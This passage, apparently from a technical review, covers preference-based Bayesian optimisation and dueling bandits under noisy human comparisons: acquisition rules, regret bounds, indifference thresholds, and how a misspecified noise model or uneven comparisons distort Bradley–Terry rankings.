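EUBO(x, x′) = E[max(f(x), f(x′))].

Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *qEUBO*, extend it to questions with more than two options.

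If the person never errs and only one question remains, the pair with the highest EUBO score is the best question to ask. Recommending the winner of a pair yields the larger of its two utilities, so a question is worth at least its EUBO score. For any question, the optimiser would recommend one option after each of the two possible answers. Asking the person to compare those two options instead would be worth at least as much, because the person would always pick the better one. No question can therefore be worth more than the highest EUBO score.

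When the person can err, recommending the option they choose loses, on average, the utility gap between the two options times the probability of a wrong answer. This expected loss is small when the gap is small, because a wrong answer loses little, and when the gap is large, because wrong answers are rare. Under the logistic link it peaks at 0.28/β, when the gap is 1.28/β. The pair that EUBO picks is therefore worth at most 0.28/β less than the best question put to an error-free person. For the probit link, Lin and colleagues prove a bound of 0.43σ, and maximising the expected loss directly tightens this to 0.24σ.

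These limits are uninformative when one more answer can add only a little expected utility. Suppose products A and B both have an expected utility of 1, and the gap between their utilities has a standard deviation of 0.1. Product C has an expected utility of 0.6, and the gap between its utility and A's has a standard deviation of 0.4. The table shows how much each comparison raises the expected utility of the recommendation if the optimiser must recommend one of the two products compared.

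| Comparison | No noise | σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A with B | 0.040 | 0.023 |
| A with C | 0.033 | 0.027 |

EUBO picks A and B in both cases because its formula does not contain σ, so noise affects the score only through the posterior. But noise hurts the close comparison more, so comparing A with C is better when σ = 0.1. The limit of 0.24σ guarantees a gain of only 0.016 here.

In simulations by Astudillo and colleagues, qEUBO's lead over other rules was largest when noise was low, as the theory suggests. They set the noise so that the simulated person erred in 10%, 20% or 30% of comparisons between options in the top 1%. Every method did worse as noise increased, but qEUBO stayed ahead on all three problems. In their main tests, which used moderate noise, qEUBO beat the other rules on five of six problems. One of those rules, an information-based rule by Nguyen and colleagues, also took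 longer to compute. Lin and colleagues likewise found that EUBO did at least as well as a rule that seeks information about the whole utility function. Their simulated people chose the worse option 10% of the time, however close the two options were in utility.

### Including noise in the look-ahead

Wu and Gardner take noise into account when they value a question. Their knowledge gradient works out the posterior mean of every setting after each possible answer, takes the highest mean in each case, and weights the two by the probabilities of the answers:

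KG(x, x′) = P(x wins) · max E[f(z) | x wins] + P(x′ wins) · max E[f(z) | x′ wins],

where each maximum runs over all settings z. Earlier work approximated this quantity because a comparison makes the posterior non-Gaussian. Wu and Gardner show that under the probit link the new means have an exact formula, the same one that gave the update in the temperature example. The only approximation left is the Gaussian posterior before the question. The best setting after an answer may also be one that nobody has tried. In the temperature example, the highest expected utility after the operator preferred 150 °C to 130 °C is at about 152 °C.

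The knowledge gradient was tested on six functions with two to seven dimensions. Each function had 20 runs, and each run used 100 questions after an initial set. The noise made 10% or 30% of comparisons among the top 1% of options wrong. At 10%, the knowledge gradient beat EUBO, random questions and a version of expected improvement on all but one function. At 30%, it still beat nearly all of the alternatives.

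Accounting for noise helps only if the assumed amount is about right. In a case study on the two-dimensional Levy function, the simulated person never erred, but the knowledge gradient assumed noise. The knowledge gradient kept the two options in each pair apart, on either side of the estimated optimum, while EUBO placed both close to the optimum. After 50 questions, EUBO had a regret of 0.0182, against 0.0191 for the knowledge gradient. That difference is too small to favour either rule, but the case shows how the assumed σ affects which pairs are chosen for comparison.

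### Comparing only with the previous product

EUBO normally proposes two new options per question, which is wasteful when products are slow to make, as on the extruder. Erarslan and colleagues therefore tested three versions of EUBO on a fixed budget of 30 units. The standard version used two new products per question, the consecutive version compared one new product with the previous one, and the third compared each new product with five earlier ones.

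When making and judging a product each used one unit of the budget, the consecutive version had the lowest mean inference regret on six of seven functions. When judging used none of the budget, five comparisons per product worked best on all seven functions. When making products used none of the budget, the standard version was best on all seven.

The paper calls the penalty for consecutive comparisons in this last case small. It often was for simple regret, but it was larger for the final recommendation. On Levy13, for example, inference regret was 0.002 for the standard version and 0.071 for the consecutive one. However, the consecutive version's regret on that function was only 0.011 when products cost one unit each and the budget covered half as many rounds. The recommendation apparently worsened with more answers, so part of the penalty may come from an unstable fit.

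A fixed reference also limits which comparisons are useful. Suppose the last product was poor and two promising settings would both be about 0.3 better. With σ = γ = 0.04, the operator will almost certainly answer "better" whichever one the machine makes next, so the optimiser learns almost nothing about which of the two is better. It needs one round to make a good reference and another to compare a different setting with it.

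A more flexible policy could choose one new product or two, whichever gives more expected information per unit of cost. Erarslan and colleagues suggest this but did not test it. Bıyık and colleagues instead subtract the cost from the expected information, and prove that their method should stop when even the best question has a cost greater than the value of its information. Subtracting requires someone to decide how many minutes of an operator's time one bit of information is worth.

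### Reusing options and repeating questions

In ordinary Bayesian optimisation, measuring the best option again often gains little. But a comparison doesn't measure utility directly, so utility remains uncertain even at options the person has already judged, as *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026) points out. It is also useful to compare new options with the best one so far. Astudillo and colleagues show that expected improvement can fail because it ignores the value of such comparisons. In their example, one of four options looks best and its utility is certain. Expected improvement compares two of the others with each other forever, so the comparisons never show whether either is better than the first.

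Repeating the same question is a different matter. Suppose an answer is correct with probability a, and the model gives probability u that the first option is better. A formula from one of Astudillo and colleagues' proofs then gives the information in the next answer:

information = h(au + (1 − a)(1 − u)) − h(a),

where h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p. The table starts from even odds, u = 0.5, and gives the information in bits.

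| Chance of a correct answer | First answer | Second answer | Third, if the first two agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.029 | 0.028 | 0.025 |
| 76% | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.070 |
| 95% | 0.714 | 0.167 | 0.010 |

If all questions cost the same, a new pair with even odds and equally reliable answers is always at least as informative as a repeat. But a repeat can be better value when a new question requires making a new product. If making the product costs as much as a judgement, the new question gives half the information per unit of cost shown in the first column. At 76% accuracy that is 0.10 bits, so a second answer about the same pair is worth getting, but a third is not if the first two agree. At 60% both repeats are worthwhile, and at 95% neither is. If the first two answers disagree, the odds are even again, so a third answer is worth as much as the first.

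This calculation treats every pair as separate, which favours repeating the same comparison. In a Gaussian process, comparing two nearby settings also provides information about the original pair, and may show which direction increases utility. Repeating also helps less if the operator remembers the first answer or if the error comes from the batch.

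## How regret depends on noise when the model is correct

Even with a correct model of a person's errors, an optimiser needs more answers than it would if the person never erred. The number of extra answers depends on the size of the errors, and above all on how quickly the person becomes unreliable as two options get closer in utility.

### How fast reliability falls

Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, describe this with a comparison oracle, an idealised judge who picks the better of two options with probability at least

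1/2 + min(δ₀, μ|Δ|^(κ−1)),

where Δ is the utility gap. The second term is the judge's advantage over guessing. The constant μ sets its size, δ₀ caps it, and the noise exponent κ, which is at least 1, determines how fast it shrinks. With κ = 1 the advantage is the same for every gap. With κ = 2, halving the gap halves the advantage, and with κ = 3 it leaves only a quarter.

Smooth links such as the probit and logistic have κ = 2, because both curves are nearly straight around a gap of zero. For a small gap Δ, the better option wins with probability about 1/2 + 0.28Δ/σ under the probit link and 1/2 + βΔ/4 under the logistic link. A κ between 1 and 2 requires an error distribution with a much sharper peak at zero than the normal distribution.

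The exponent matters because the number of answers needed to confirm an advantage grows with the inverse square of that advantage. The table shows how many answers are needed to establish which option is better, at 5% significance and 80% power, for a person who follows the probit link with σ = 0.04 and for a judge who is right 76% of the time at any gap.

| Gap | Correct under the probit link | Answers needed | Answers needed by the 76% judge |
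|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 76% | 27 | 27 |
| 0.004 | 52.8% | 2,500 | 27 |
| 0.0004 | 50.3% | 250,000 | 27 |

Jamieson and colleagues derive limits on optimisation from this. They consider utilities with a single peak that curve downwards everywhere at some minimum rate. After T questions about options with d settings, no method can guarantee an inference regret below the order of

(d/T)^(1/(2(κ−1))) if κ > 1, or exp(−cT/d) if κ = 1,

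where c is a constant. Their own algorithm improves one setting at a time and does not need to know κ. Up to logarithmic factors, its regret is at most d times the first expression when κ > 1, and of order exp(−c√(T/d)) when κ = 1.

With κ = 2 and normal errors, the limit is proportional to σ√(d/T). Halving the regret therefore takes four times as many answers, as does keeping it the same when the person is twice as noisy. But the regret keeps falling towards zero as long as the person keeps answering. The same limit applies to noisy scores, so asking for comparisons instead of scores does not change how regret falls with T.

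A judge with κ = 1 is far easier to learn from. Scheinberg and Xiong note in *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* (2026) that repeating a question can simulate an error-free judge if the judge's advantage over guessing is fixed. A majority vote that is right 99% of the time takes about 130 answers from a judge who is right 60% of the time, and about 540 from one who is right 55% of the time. With κ = 2, no fixed number of repeats is enough, because the advantage shrinks with the gap as the search approaches the optimum. In Lin and colleagues' tests of EUBO, the simulated people had κ = 1, erring 10% of the time at any gap, so those tests were probably too easy near the optimum.

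The proof of the lower bound uses a deliberately hard case, in which the optimum is at one of many corners of a box so small that T answers cannot reveal which corner it is. Over a wider range, knowing the shape of f can help. For example, suppose the extruder's utility is a parabola like the earlier one, 1 − ((t − t*)/100)², and the best temperature t* is either 145 °C or 155 °C. With σ = 0.04, comparing these two temperatures directly identifies t* correctly 57% of the time. Comparing 100 °C with 200 °C identifies it correctly 96% of the time, because the utility is 0.1 higher at whichever of the two is closer to t*. This works only if the curve is known to be symmetric, which is rarely the case.

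### A noise floor that comes from the proof

Wang, Wang and Johansson (2025), in *Preference-based optimization from noisy pairwise comparisons*, reach what looks like a gloomier result. Their method tries a small step of fixed length δ in a random direction, asks whether the result is better, and moves towards or away from the trial point accordingly. They prove that the average steepness of the utility at the points visited is at most of order

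T^(−1/2) + s + s_f,

where s measures the noise in the slope of the perceived utility and s_f the noise in the perceived utility itself. Neither noise term shrinks as T grows, so the bound does not rule out a search that never settles at a peak.

However, this is an upper bound, and its noise terms come from conservative steps in the proof. One step subtracts twice the average size of the error, as if every error pushed the search the wrong way, but errors that are equally likely in both directions largely cancel. A person with σ = 0.04 is right 64% of the time about a gap of 0.02, so 100 answers move the search the right way about 64 times and the wrong way about 36 times.

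Other results confirm that this kind of noise need not leave a permanent error. The algorithm by Jamieson and colleagues drives regret to zero with normally distributed errors, at least for single-peaked utilities. *Lipschitz Dueling Bandits over Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) cites a 2017 algorithm by Kumagai whose cumulative regret over T questions grows as √(T log T) under a convex loss, so its average regret per question also goes to zero. The method by Wang and colleagues converged in their simulations at both noise levels they tried.

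The last line of the proof contains another term that stays constant when δ is fixed. This term is a multiple of δ that the theorem's statement omits, and it would remain even if the person never erred. A smaller δ would reduce it but enlarge the term for s_f, which the proof divides by δ.

Regret can still have a real floor under the paper's broad assumptions, which allow lopsided errors that differ between options. Suppose a person usually underrates an option slightly and occasionally overrates it a lot. That option can lose most of its comparisons with one whose average perceived utility is lower, and repeating the comparison will not correct this.

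### Regret bounds for preferential Bayesian optimisation

The extruder's utility curve may have several peaks, so theorems about single-peaked functions do not cover it. Regret bounds for preferential Bayesian optimisation instead assume that f is smooth as measured by a known kernel, with a known limit on its complexity. They also assume that the logistic link is exact, so they do not apply if the link is wrong or answers are corrupted.

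These bounds depend on the maximum information gain,

Γ(T) = max ½ log det(I + K/λ),

where K is the matrix of prior covariances between the utility gaps of T pairs, λ plays the role of the noise variance, and the maximum runs over all choices of T pairs. It measures how much T answers could reveal about f if each were a noisy measurement of a gap. In the earlier temperature example, with λ = 0.5, one comparison of 130 °C with 150 °C contributes 0.75 to this quantity, and a repeat raises the total only to 1.03. Because later answers overlap with earlier ones in this way, Γ(T) grows more slowly than T.

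The growth rate of Γ(T) depends on the kernel. For the kernel in the temperature example, which assumes very smooth curves, Γ(T) grows only as a power of log T. For the Matérn kernels, which allow rougher curves, it grows as T^(d/(2ν+d)), where ν measures smoothness.

Xu and colleagues keep every utility function whose log-likelihood is within a chosen margin of the best fit. Their method compares each new option with the previous one, as in the extruder study. It picks the new option that could beat the previous one by the most under any function still in the set.

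*A Finite Time Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization* (Lazzaro, Buffelli and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simpler rule. The rule draws two utility functions from an approximate posterior and finds the best option under each. The person then compares these two options. While the model is uncertain, the draws differ and the comparisons cover a wide range of options. As the posterior narrows, both options move towards the optimum.

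The method in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* works in rounds. In each round it compares the pairs whose gaps are most uncertain, and at the end of the round it discards options that would almost certainly lose to another. With 30 questions, the rounds would contain 6, 14 and 10. Answers do not affect which questions are asked in the same round, and this independence narrows the confidence intervals by a factor of order √Γ(T).

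The table compares the three guarantees for a problem with three settings, ignoring logarithmic factors. The last two columns show how many times more questions it takes to halve the guaranteed average regret.

| Method | Cumulative regret | Very smooth kernel | Matérn kernel, ν = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the previous option | (Γ(T)T)^(3/4) | 16 | no guarantee |
| Thompson sampling | Γ(T)√T | 4 | 256 |
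| Elimination in rounds | √(Γ(T)T) | 4 | 9 |

"No guarantee" means that the bound grows faster than T, not that the method fails. The bound for Thompson sampling matches that of its counterpart that learns from scores, and the bound for elimination in rounds matches the best known order for any method that learns from scores. The elimination bound holds only once T is large enough. The argument that no method could do better is only informal, because the known lower bound assumes normal errors, while the logistic link corresponds to Gumbel errors.

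### Why very large gaps inflate the bounds

The slope of the link is the change in the win rate per unit change in the utility gap. Under the logistic link with β = 1, it is p(1 − p), where p is the win rate. It equals 1/4 at a gap of zero and about 1/22,000 at a gap of 10. The error in the estimated gap is the error in the estimated win rate divided by the slope, so the same small error in the win rate produces an error in the gap thousands of times larger at a gap of 10 than at zero.

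For example, win rates of 99.9% and 99.99% correspond to gaps of 6.9 and 9.2. Even 1,000 answers may not be enough to distinguish them, since a person with the lower rate has a 37% chance of making no mistakes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this saturation in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*. An optimiser does not need to distinguish these gaps, because the losing option is plainly worse in both cases.

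If a proof does not account for which pairs the optimiser compares, it must use the smallest slope over all possible pairs, which gives the constant of about 22,000 for utilities between −5 and 5. In the analysis by Lazzaro and colleagues, the square root of this constant multiplies most of the width of the confidence intervals. The constant also multiplies λ inside Γ(T), which amounts to treating every answer as no more informative than one about the most unequal pair.

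A bound proportional to this constant gets worse as the person becomes more reliable. If β doubles while the utilities stay the same, the person makes fewer mistakes, but the constant rises from 22,000 to about 243 million.

Two papers from September 2026 remove the constant from the part of the bound that grows as √T, for very general classes of utility function. Ben Yahmed and colleagues choose the pair of options that maximises the sum of their estimated utilities plus the uncertainty about the gap between them. Zhang and colleagues first choose the option with the highest estimated utility, then an opponent that also has a high estimated utility and whose gap to the first option is uncertain.

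Both methods rely on comparing good options with each other. The gap between two options cannot exceed their combined shortfall from the optimum, so if both are nearly optimal, the slope is close to 1/4. If only one is good, the gap can be large and the answer uninformative. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a learner should keep both options good even if only the first one counts. Elimination in rounds has a similar effect, because only good options remain in later rounds.

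The constant still appears in a large term that grows much more slowly than √T. If utility is linear in three settings and lies between −5 and 5, the bound by Ben Yahmed and colleagues is of order 6√T + 590,000, ignoring logarithms and fixed factors. After a million questions, this is about 600,000. That is much lower than earlier bounds for the linear case, which give about 66 million, more than the regret of 10 million from always making the worst possible choices. The fixed term remains larger than the √T term until about 10 billion questions. In the linear bound by Zhang and colleagues, the corresponding term contains the square of the constant.

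None of these numbers is a useful forecast for someone who answers 30 questions. The advice to compare good options with each other is more useful, and experiments support it. In simulations with 30 options and 2,000 questions, the method by Ben Yahmed and colleagues had lower regret than most of the other methods tested. Elimination in rounds did about as well in the test with a kernel.

### When answers are nearly deterministic

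Regret should fall when a person rarely errs. Di, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, seek a bound with this property for utilities that are linear in d features. Their headline result is of order

d√(Σ vₜ) + d,

where vₜ = p(1 − p) is the variance of the answer to question t. If every answer is close to a coin toss, the variances are near 1/4 and the bound grows as d√T. If every answer is certain, the variances are zero and only d remains.

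The full theorem is less encouraging, because it divides the first term by m, the smallest slope of the link. Under the logistic link with β = 1, the slope and the variance both equal p(1 − p), so every answer has a variance of at least m. The first term is then at least d√(T/m), which rises as answers to the most unequal pairs become more predictable. The promised improvement appears only if one treats m as a constant. The theorem does not cover a judge who never errs, because the link would then be a step with no minimum slope.

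Intuitively, less noise should mean less regret, and the simulations fit this better than the theorem does. Di and colleagues ran 4,000 rounds with 32 options and multiplied the utilities by 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. Larger multipliers made the answers more certain, and their algorithm's regret fell with each increase.

Low noise probably helps most early on, when reliable answers quickly rule out poor options. Near the optimum, the options being compared have almost equal values, so under any smooth link the answers become nearly random. A person with σ = 0.01 picks the better option only 53% of the time when the values differ by 0.001, the same accuracy as a person with σ = 0.04 when they differ by 0.004. Less noise therefore lets the search get closer to the optimum before it slows down.

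### Gaps inside the indifference threshold

With normal errors, an indifference threshold does not set a limit on accuracy. A person states no preference when they perceive a gap smaller than γ, but the perceived gap sometimes exceeds γ even when the true gap is tiny, more often in favour of the better option. The noise exponent is still 2, and the threshold changes only the number of answers needed.

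The table shows how many answers it takes to measure a very small gap to a given precision, relative to the number needed from a person with the same σ and no threshold. The figures apply when the optimiser knows σ and γ.

| γ/σ | "The same" allowed | Forced choice, with random guesses inside the band |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 90 |
| 5 | 110 | 270,000 |

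When γ equals σ, allowing people to answer "the same" reduces the number of answers needed, because the remaining preferences come from larger perceived gaps and are more reliable. When γ is several times σ, forcing people to choose is extremely wasteful, because nearly all their answers are random guesses.

Less noise can make small differences harder to detect when a person has a threshold. If the threshold γ is 0.04, reducing σ from 0.016 to 0.008 means that detecting a tiny gap takes about 16 times as many direct comparisons, because the perceived gap rarely exceeds the threshold.

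With a hard band and no noise, direct comparison cannot rank two products whose utilities are within γ of each other, but comparing each with a third product sometimes can. Suppose γ = 0.04 and two products have utilities of 1.00 and 0.97. The person will always call them "the same". But if each is compared with a third product of utility 0.95, the person prefers the first to the third, because the gap is 0.05, and calls the second and third "the same", because the gap is only 0.02. The first product must therefore be better than the second. This inference is possible because indifference is intransitive, as in Luce's coffee example.

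The third product needs a utility of at least 0.93 and below 0.96, or above 1.01 and at most 1.04. If the first product is the best possible, only the lower range is available. On the parabola with its peak at 150 °C, products made about 20 to 26 °C away from the peak fall in that lower range. A slightly inferior product can thus be a better reference than another excellent product. Finding such a reference gets harder as the search proceeds, because each range is only as wide as the difference in utility between the two products being compared, and that difference shrinks. If there are few options and none falls in either range, no sequence of comparisons can separate the two products, but choosing the wrong one then loses at most γ in utility.

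### Bandits that allow indifference

Bengs, Haddenhorst and Hüllermeier (2023), in *Identifying Copeland Winners in Dueling Bandits with Indifferences*, study comparisons that can be answered "first", "second" or "the same", without assuming any latent utility. Each pair of options has its own probabilities for the three answers. Against each rival, an option scores one point if the most likely answer is a preference for that option, and half a point if the most likely answer is "the same". The goal is to find a Copeland winner, which is an option with the highest total score, with a small chance of error.

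This score automatically uses comparisons with third options. With utilities of 1.00, 0.97 and 0.95 and a hard band of 0.04, the three products score 1.5, 1 and 0.5 points, so the best one wins even though the person cannot tell it from the runner-up. The scores are the same if the person also makes normally distributed errors with σ = 0.04.

In the worst case, any algorithm needs on the order of n²/D² answers, where n is the number of options and D is the smallest difference between the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely answers. The algorithm by Bengs and colleagues nearly matches this limit. If the preferences satisfy a form of transitivity, a refined version replaces n² with n log n.

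A small D is a serious problem when answers follow the three-outcome model. With σ = γ = 0.04, a person comparing products of utility 1.00 and 0.97 answers "the same" 46% of the time, "better" 43% and "worse" 11%. At 5% significance and 80% power, it takes about 6,700 answers to establish that "the same" is more likely than "better", but only about 40 to establish that "better" is more likely than "worse". An optimiser that assumes a latent utility needs only the second fact to rank the two products. The Copeland score is worth the extra data mainly when no single utility can explain the answers, for instance when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

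## Which errors in the noise model mislead the optimiser

All these regret bounds assume that the optimiser has a correct model of how people err. Some errors in that model only slow learning, and the optimiser still finds the best option once the person has answered enough questions. Other errors shift the apparent optimum, so more answers only increase confidence in the wrong option.

The table sorts common errors by the order in which a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the options, given unlimited answers and no prior.

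| Error | All pairs compared equally often | Some pairs compared more than others |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong σ or β | Correct | Correct |
| Wrong link shape | Correct | Can be wrong |
| Random guesses and slips | Correct, but needs more answers | Can be wrong |
| Noise that differs between options | Can be wrong | Can be wrong |
| Consistent bias | Can be wrong | Can be wrong |

### A wrong noise scale

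Comparisons determine only the product of β and each utility gap, so a wrong β rescales the fitted gaps but leaves the options in the same order.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) states a general version of this. Inverse reinforcement learning infers what people want from how they act. It often assumes a Boltzmann model, in which people choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × value), which for two actions is the logistic link. Skalse and Abate treat two reward functions as equivalent if they rank all policies, or ways of acting, in the same order. By that measure, the Boltzmann model tolerates any error in β. The proof comes from *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which also shows that a model of people as perfect optimisers tolerates no misspecification.

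The Boltzmann model is far more sensitive to errors in the discount factor, the weight people give to later rewards. Even a tiny error can lead to a reward function almost unrelated to the true one. For example, a deal that pays 90 today and costs 100 tomorrow is worth nothing to someone with a discount factor of 0.9, but −1 to someone with a factor of 0.91. When large amounts nearly cancel, a small error in the factor can outweigh the true difference in value between options. An extruder operator who judges one finished product at a time does not weigh earlier rewards against later ones.

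The result about β assumes that the learner has the exact choice probabilities, which would take unlimited data. With few answers, the assumed β determines how quickly they override a fixed prior. Suppose two settings differ in utility by 1, and the model initially gives the first a 90% probability of being better. The person's β is 1, so they pick the better setting 73% of the time. Each answer changes the log odds by the assumed β, and the optimiser switches to the second setting once the odds favour it.

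| Assumed β | Lead in votes needed to switch | Average answers needed if the second is better | Chance of ever switching if the first is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9 | 19.5 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 3 | 6.5 | 5% |
| 4 | 1 | 2.2 | 37% |

Assuming too much noise makes the optimiser take three times as long here, while assuming too little makes it reject the better setting more than a third of the time. More answers about the same pair would eventually correct that mistake, but an overconfident optimiser is likely to query a different pair instead.

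Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) recommend erring on the side of a low β in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. They prove that when a person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β grows. If the person never errs, the true reward function has the highest likelihood under any assumed β, but it may be tied with others. At β = 0 every reward function has the same likelihood, so the learner learns nothing. Underestimating β therefore doesn't make a wrong reward function more likely than the true one when the person never errs, but it can slow learning.

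Ghosal and colleagues estimate β beforehand by asking people to give feedback according to a reward function the researchers already know. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) considers this calibration necessary. It would be difficult with the extruder, because nobody can tell an operator how good a product is supposed to taste.

The assumed β also affects which queries the learner selects. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when β was low, and less informative when it was high. A learner that assumes the wrong β may therefore select the less informative kind of feedback.

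### A wrong link, with even comparisons

Fitting a logistic link to a person who follows the probit link need not change the order of the options. At the best Bradley–Terry fit, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If the person compares every pair n times, option i has

wins of i = n · Σ 1 / (1 + exp(−(f(i) − f(j)))),

where the sum runs over its rivals j. Raising f(i) raises every term, so an option with more wins must have a higher fitted utility. The fit therefore ranks options by total wins, also called the Borda count, whatever process produced the answers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) shows that this holds even when the answers depend on something the model leaves out, such as who is answering.

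*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) adds that total wins give the right order under strong transitivity, which means that a better option does at least as well as a worse one against every rival. A wrong link shape therefore distorts the fitted gaps but leaves the best option on top, provided that the comparisons are spread evenly across pairs.

The guarantee holds for maximum likelihood, but not for every way of fitting the model. Another common method uses the win rates to define a random walk between options and ranks each option by how often the walk visits it. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) shows that, with n options, a deviation of order 1/√n from the model is enough to make this method reverse the order of two options whose Borda counts clearly differ.

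### The same link, with uneven comparisons

Suppose four options have utilities A = 1.9, B = 2, C = 1 and D = 0, so B is the best. The person's choices follow a probit link, P = Φ(utility gap). The person compares only A with D, B with C, and C with D, with no limit on the number of repetitions. An analyst then fits a logistic link with β = 1.

| Pair | True gap | Better option wins | Gap in the logistic fit |
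|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 1.9 | 97.1% | 3.52 |
| B and C | 1 | 84.1% | 1.67 |
| C and D | 1 | 84.1% | 1.67 |

With D at zero, the fit puts A at 3.52 and B at 1.67 + 1.67 = 3.34, so it ranks A first. The probit curve approaches 100% faster than the logistic curve, so the logistic fit stretches large gaps more than small ones. It multiplies the gap of 1.9 by 1.85 but each gap of 1 by only 1.67. This favours A, because its rating comes from one lopsided comparison while B's comes from two moderate ones. Fitting a probit link to logistic answers would have the opposite effect.

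More data makes the mistake more likely. With 1,000 answers per pair, a probit fit correctly picks B about 82% of the time, while the logistic fit picks A about 80% of the time. With 10,000 answers per pair, the probit fit almost always picks B and the logistic fit almost always picks A.

The three win rates also fit the logistic model perfectly, so no test of fit could reveal the problem. One possible remedy is to learn the link from the data, requiring only that it rises with the gap. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) does this, and improved the ranking in most of its tests on real data. The method could not help here, because the win rates show only that B is as far above C as C is above D, and that A is further above D than C is. Whether A is above B depends entirely on the shape of the link.

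The person prefers B to A 54% of the time, and the logistic fit ranks B first if just over 3% of all comparisons directly compare the two. If all six pairs are compared equally often, B wins 79% of its comparisons and A wins 75%.

Picking A loses only 0.1 in utility, but uneven comparisons can do more damage when the answers depart further from the model. Tang and colleagues construct an example with five players in which only the pairs 1–2, 2–4, 3–5 and 4–5 meet. Player 2 would win 60% of games against player 3, and the win rates satisfy strong transitivity. However, player 3 wins 99% of games against player 5, while player 2 wins only 70% against player 4, who is hardly better than player 5. The fit gives player 3 a rating of 4.60 and player 2 a rating of 0.89, which implies that player 3 would win 98% of games against player 2. After 10,000 simulated games, the 90% confidence intervals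 for the two ratings were far apart. The intervals did not reveal the mistaken ranking because they measure only random error.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, explain why the choice of pairs matters. A Bradley–Terry fit minimises the average KL divergence between the true and fitted answer probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If the model is correct, the divergence can be zero for every pair, so the weights make no difference. If the model is wrong, the divergence can't be zero for every pair, and the fit reduces it on common pairs even when that increases it on rare ones. A pair that never appears has no weight, even if it contains the two best options.

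### Why optimisers create uneven comparisons

An adaptive optimiser compares some pairs more often than others to avoid wasting questions on poor options. The rule used by Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, works like that of Ben Yahmed and colleagues and favours pairs of good options. Good options are soon compared mainly with each other, and a poor option may keep a rating based on a few early comparisons. The extruder study was uneven in a different way, because each product was compared only with the one before and the one after. Its comparisons therefore formed a chain without loops, like those in the four-option example. The Gaussian process still provides some check on the link, because it connects similar settings.

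Datasets collected for other purposes also include some pairings more often than others. Tang and colleagues found that strong players tend to meet strong opponents. The correlation between opponents' ratings was 0.40 in online chess, 0.57 in Scrabble and 0.37 in a public chatbot contest judged by its users.

Concentrating on good options also limits the damage, because the gaps between options are small near the optimum and every smooth link is nearly a straight line over small gaps. In the four-option example, an optimiser that rated A at 3.52 and B at 3.34 would probably compare them next, and the answers would correct the order. The risk is greatest when the optimiser stops early or cannot compare its best candidates directly, for example because a product has gone cold.

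A more flexible model can predict worse when data are scarce. Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight datasets, including 1.5 million votes between 129 chatbots, and rejected it on all eight. Even so, simple one-number ratings predicted new results better than more flexible models in the six datasets with the fewest games per player. The flexible models could have fitted the truth more closely but needed more data. Thirty answers from an extruder operator is a small dataset, so there is a good case for keeping the simple link and adding direct comparisons between the finalists.

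### Noise that differs between options

Input-dependent noise can change the fitted ranking even when every pair is compared equally often, because it breaks strong transitivity. Suppose a chemist compares an unfamiliar molecule X, with utility 1 and σ = 2, and two familiar molecules, Y and Z, with utilities 0.8 and 0 and σ = 0.5 each. Under the probit link, X beats Y 54% of the time and Z 69% of the time, while Y beats Z 87% of the time. On average, Y wins 67% of its comparisons and X only 61%. A fit with constant noise therefore ranks Y first, although X has the higher utility and wins most of their direct comparisons.

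If the errors are also lopsided, even direct comparisons mislead. *AnyRank* (2026) gives an example in which one option scores 0.8 or 0.9 with equal probability, and another scores 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. The first has the higher average, 0.85 against 0.7, but the second wins 70% of their comparisons. A Bradley–Terry fit ranks the second above the first, and the uncertainty in this ranking shrinks as data accumulate. An optimiser meant to maximise average quality would need scores, or at least the strength of each preference, to avoid this.

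### Ignored thresholds and random slips

If people must choose one option and guess at random when the difference is below a threshold, their choices look almost the same as choices made with extra noise. When comparisons are spread evenly across the options, this guessing slows learning but does not change how the options are ranked.

Random slips are similar. If a person reverses a fraction ε of their answers at random, a true win rate p becomes

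1/2 + (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2).

A slip rate of ε multiplies the advantage over guessing by 1 − 2ε, so detecting it takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many answers, or 1.6 times as many at a slip rate of 10% and four times at 25%. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) derives the same factor for training on preferences when the data are poorly separated.

However, slips also limit how high a win rate can go, which can be serious when comparisons are uneven. Suppose, for the same three pairs as before, that the person follows a logistic link with β = 1, that B, C and D have utilities of 4, 2 and 0, and that 10% of answers are random reversals. B beats C 80% of the time and C beats D equally often, so a fit that ignores slips puts B at 2.83. A can never beat D more than 90% of the time, so its fitted utility cannot exceed 2.20. The fit ranks B above A even if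 A's true utility is 10. Including a small probability of slips in the model avoids this, because one loss in ten then no longer implies a modest gap.

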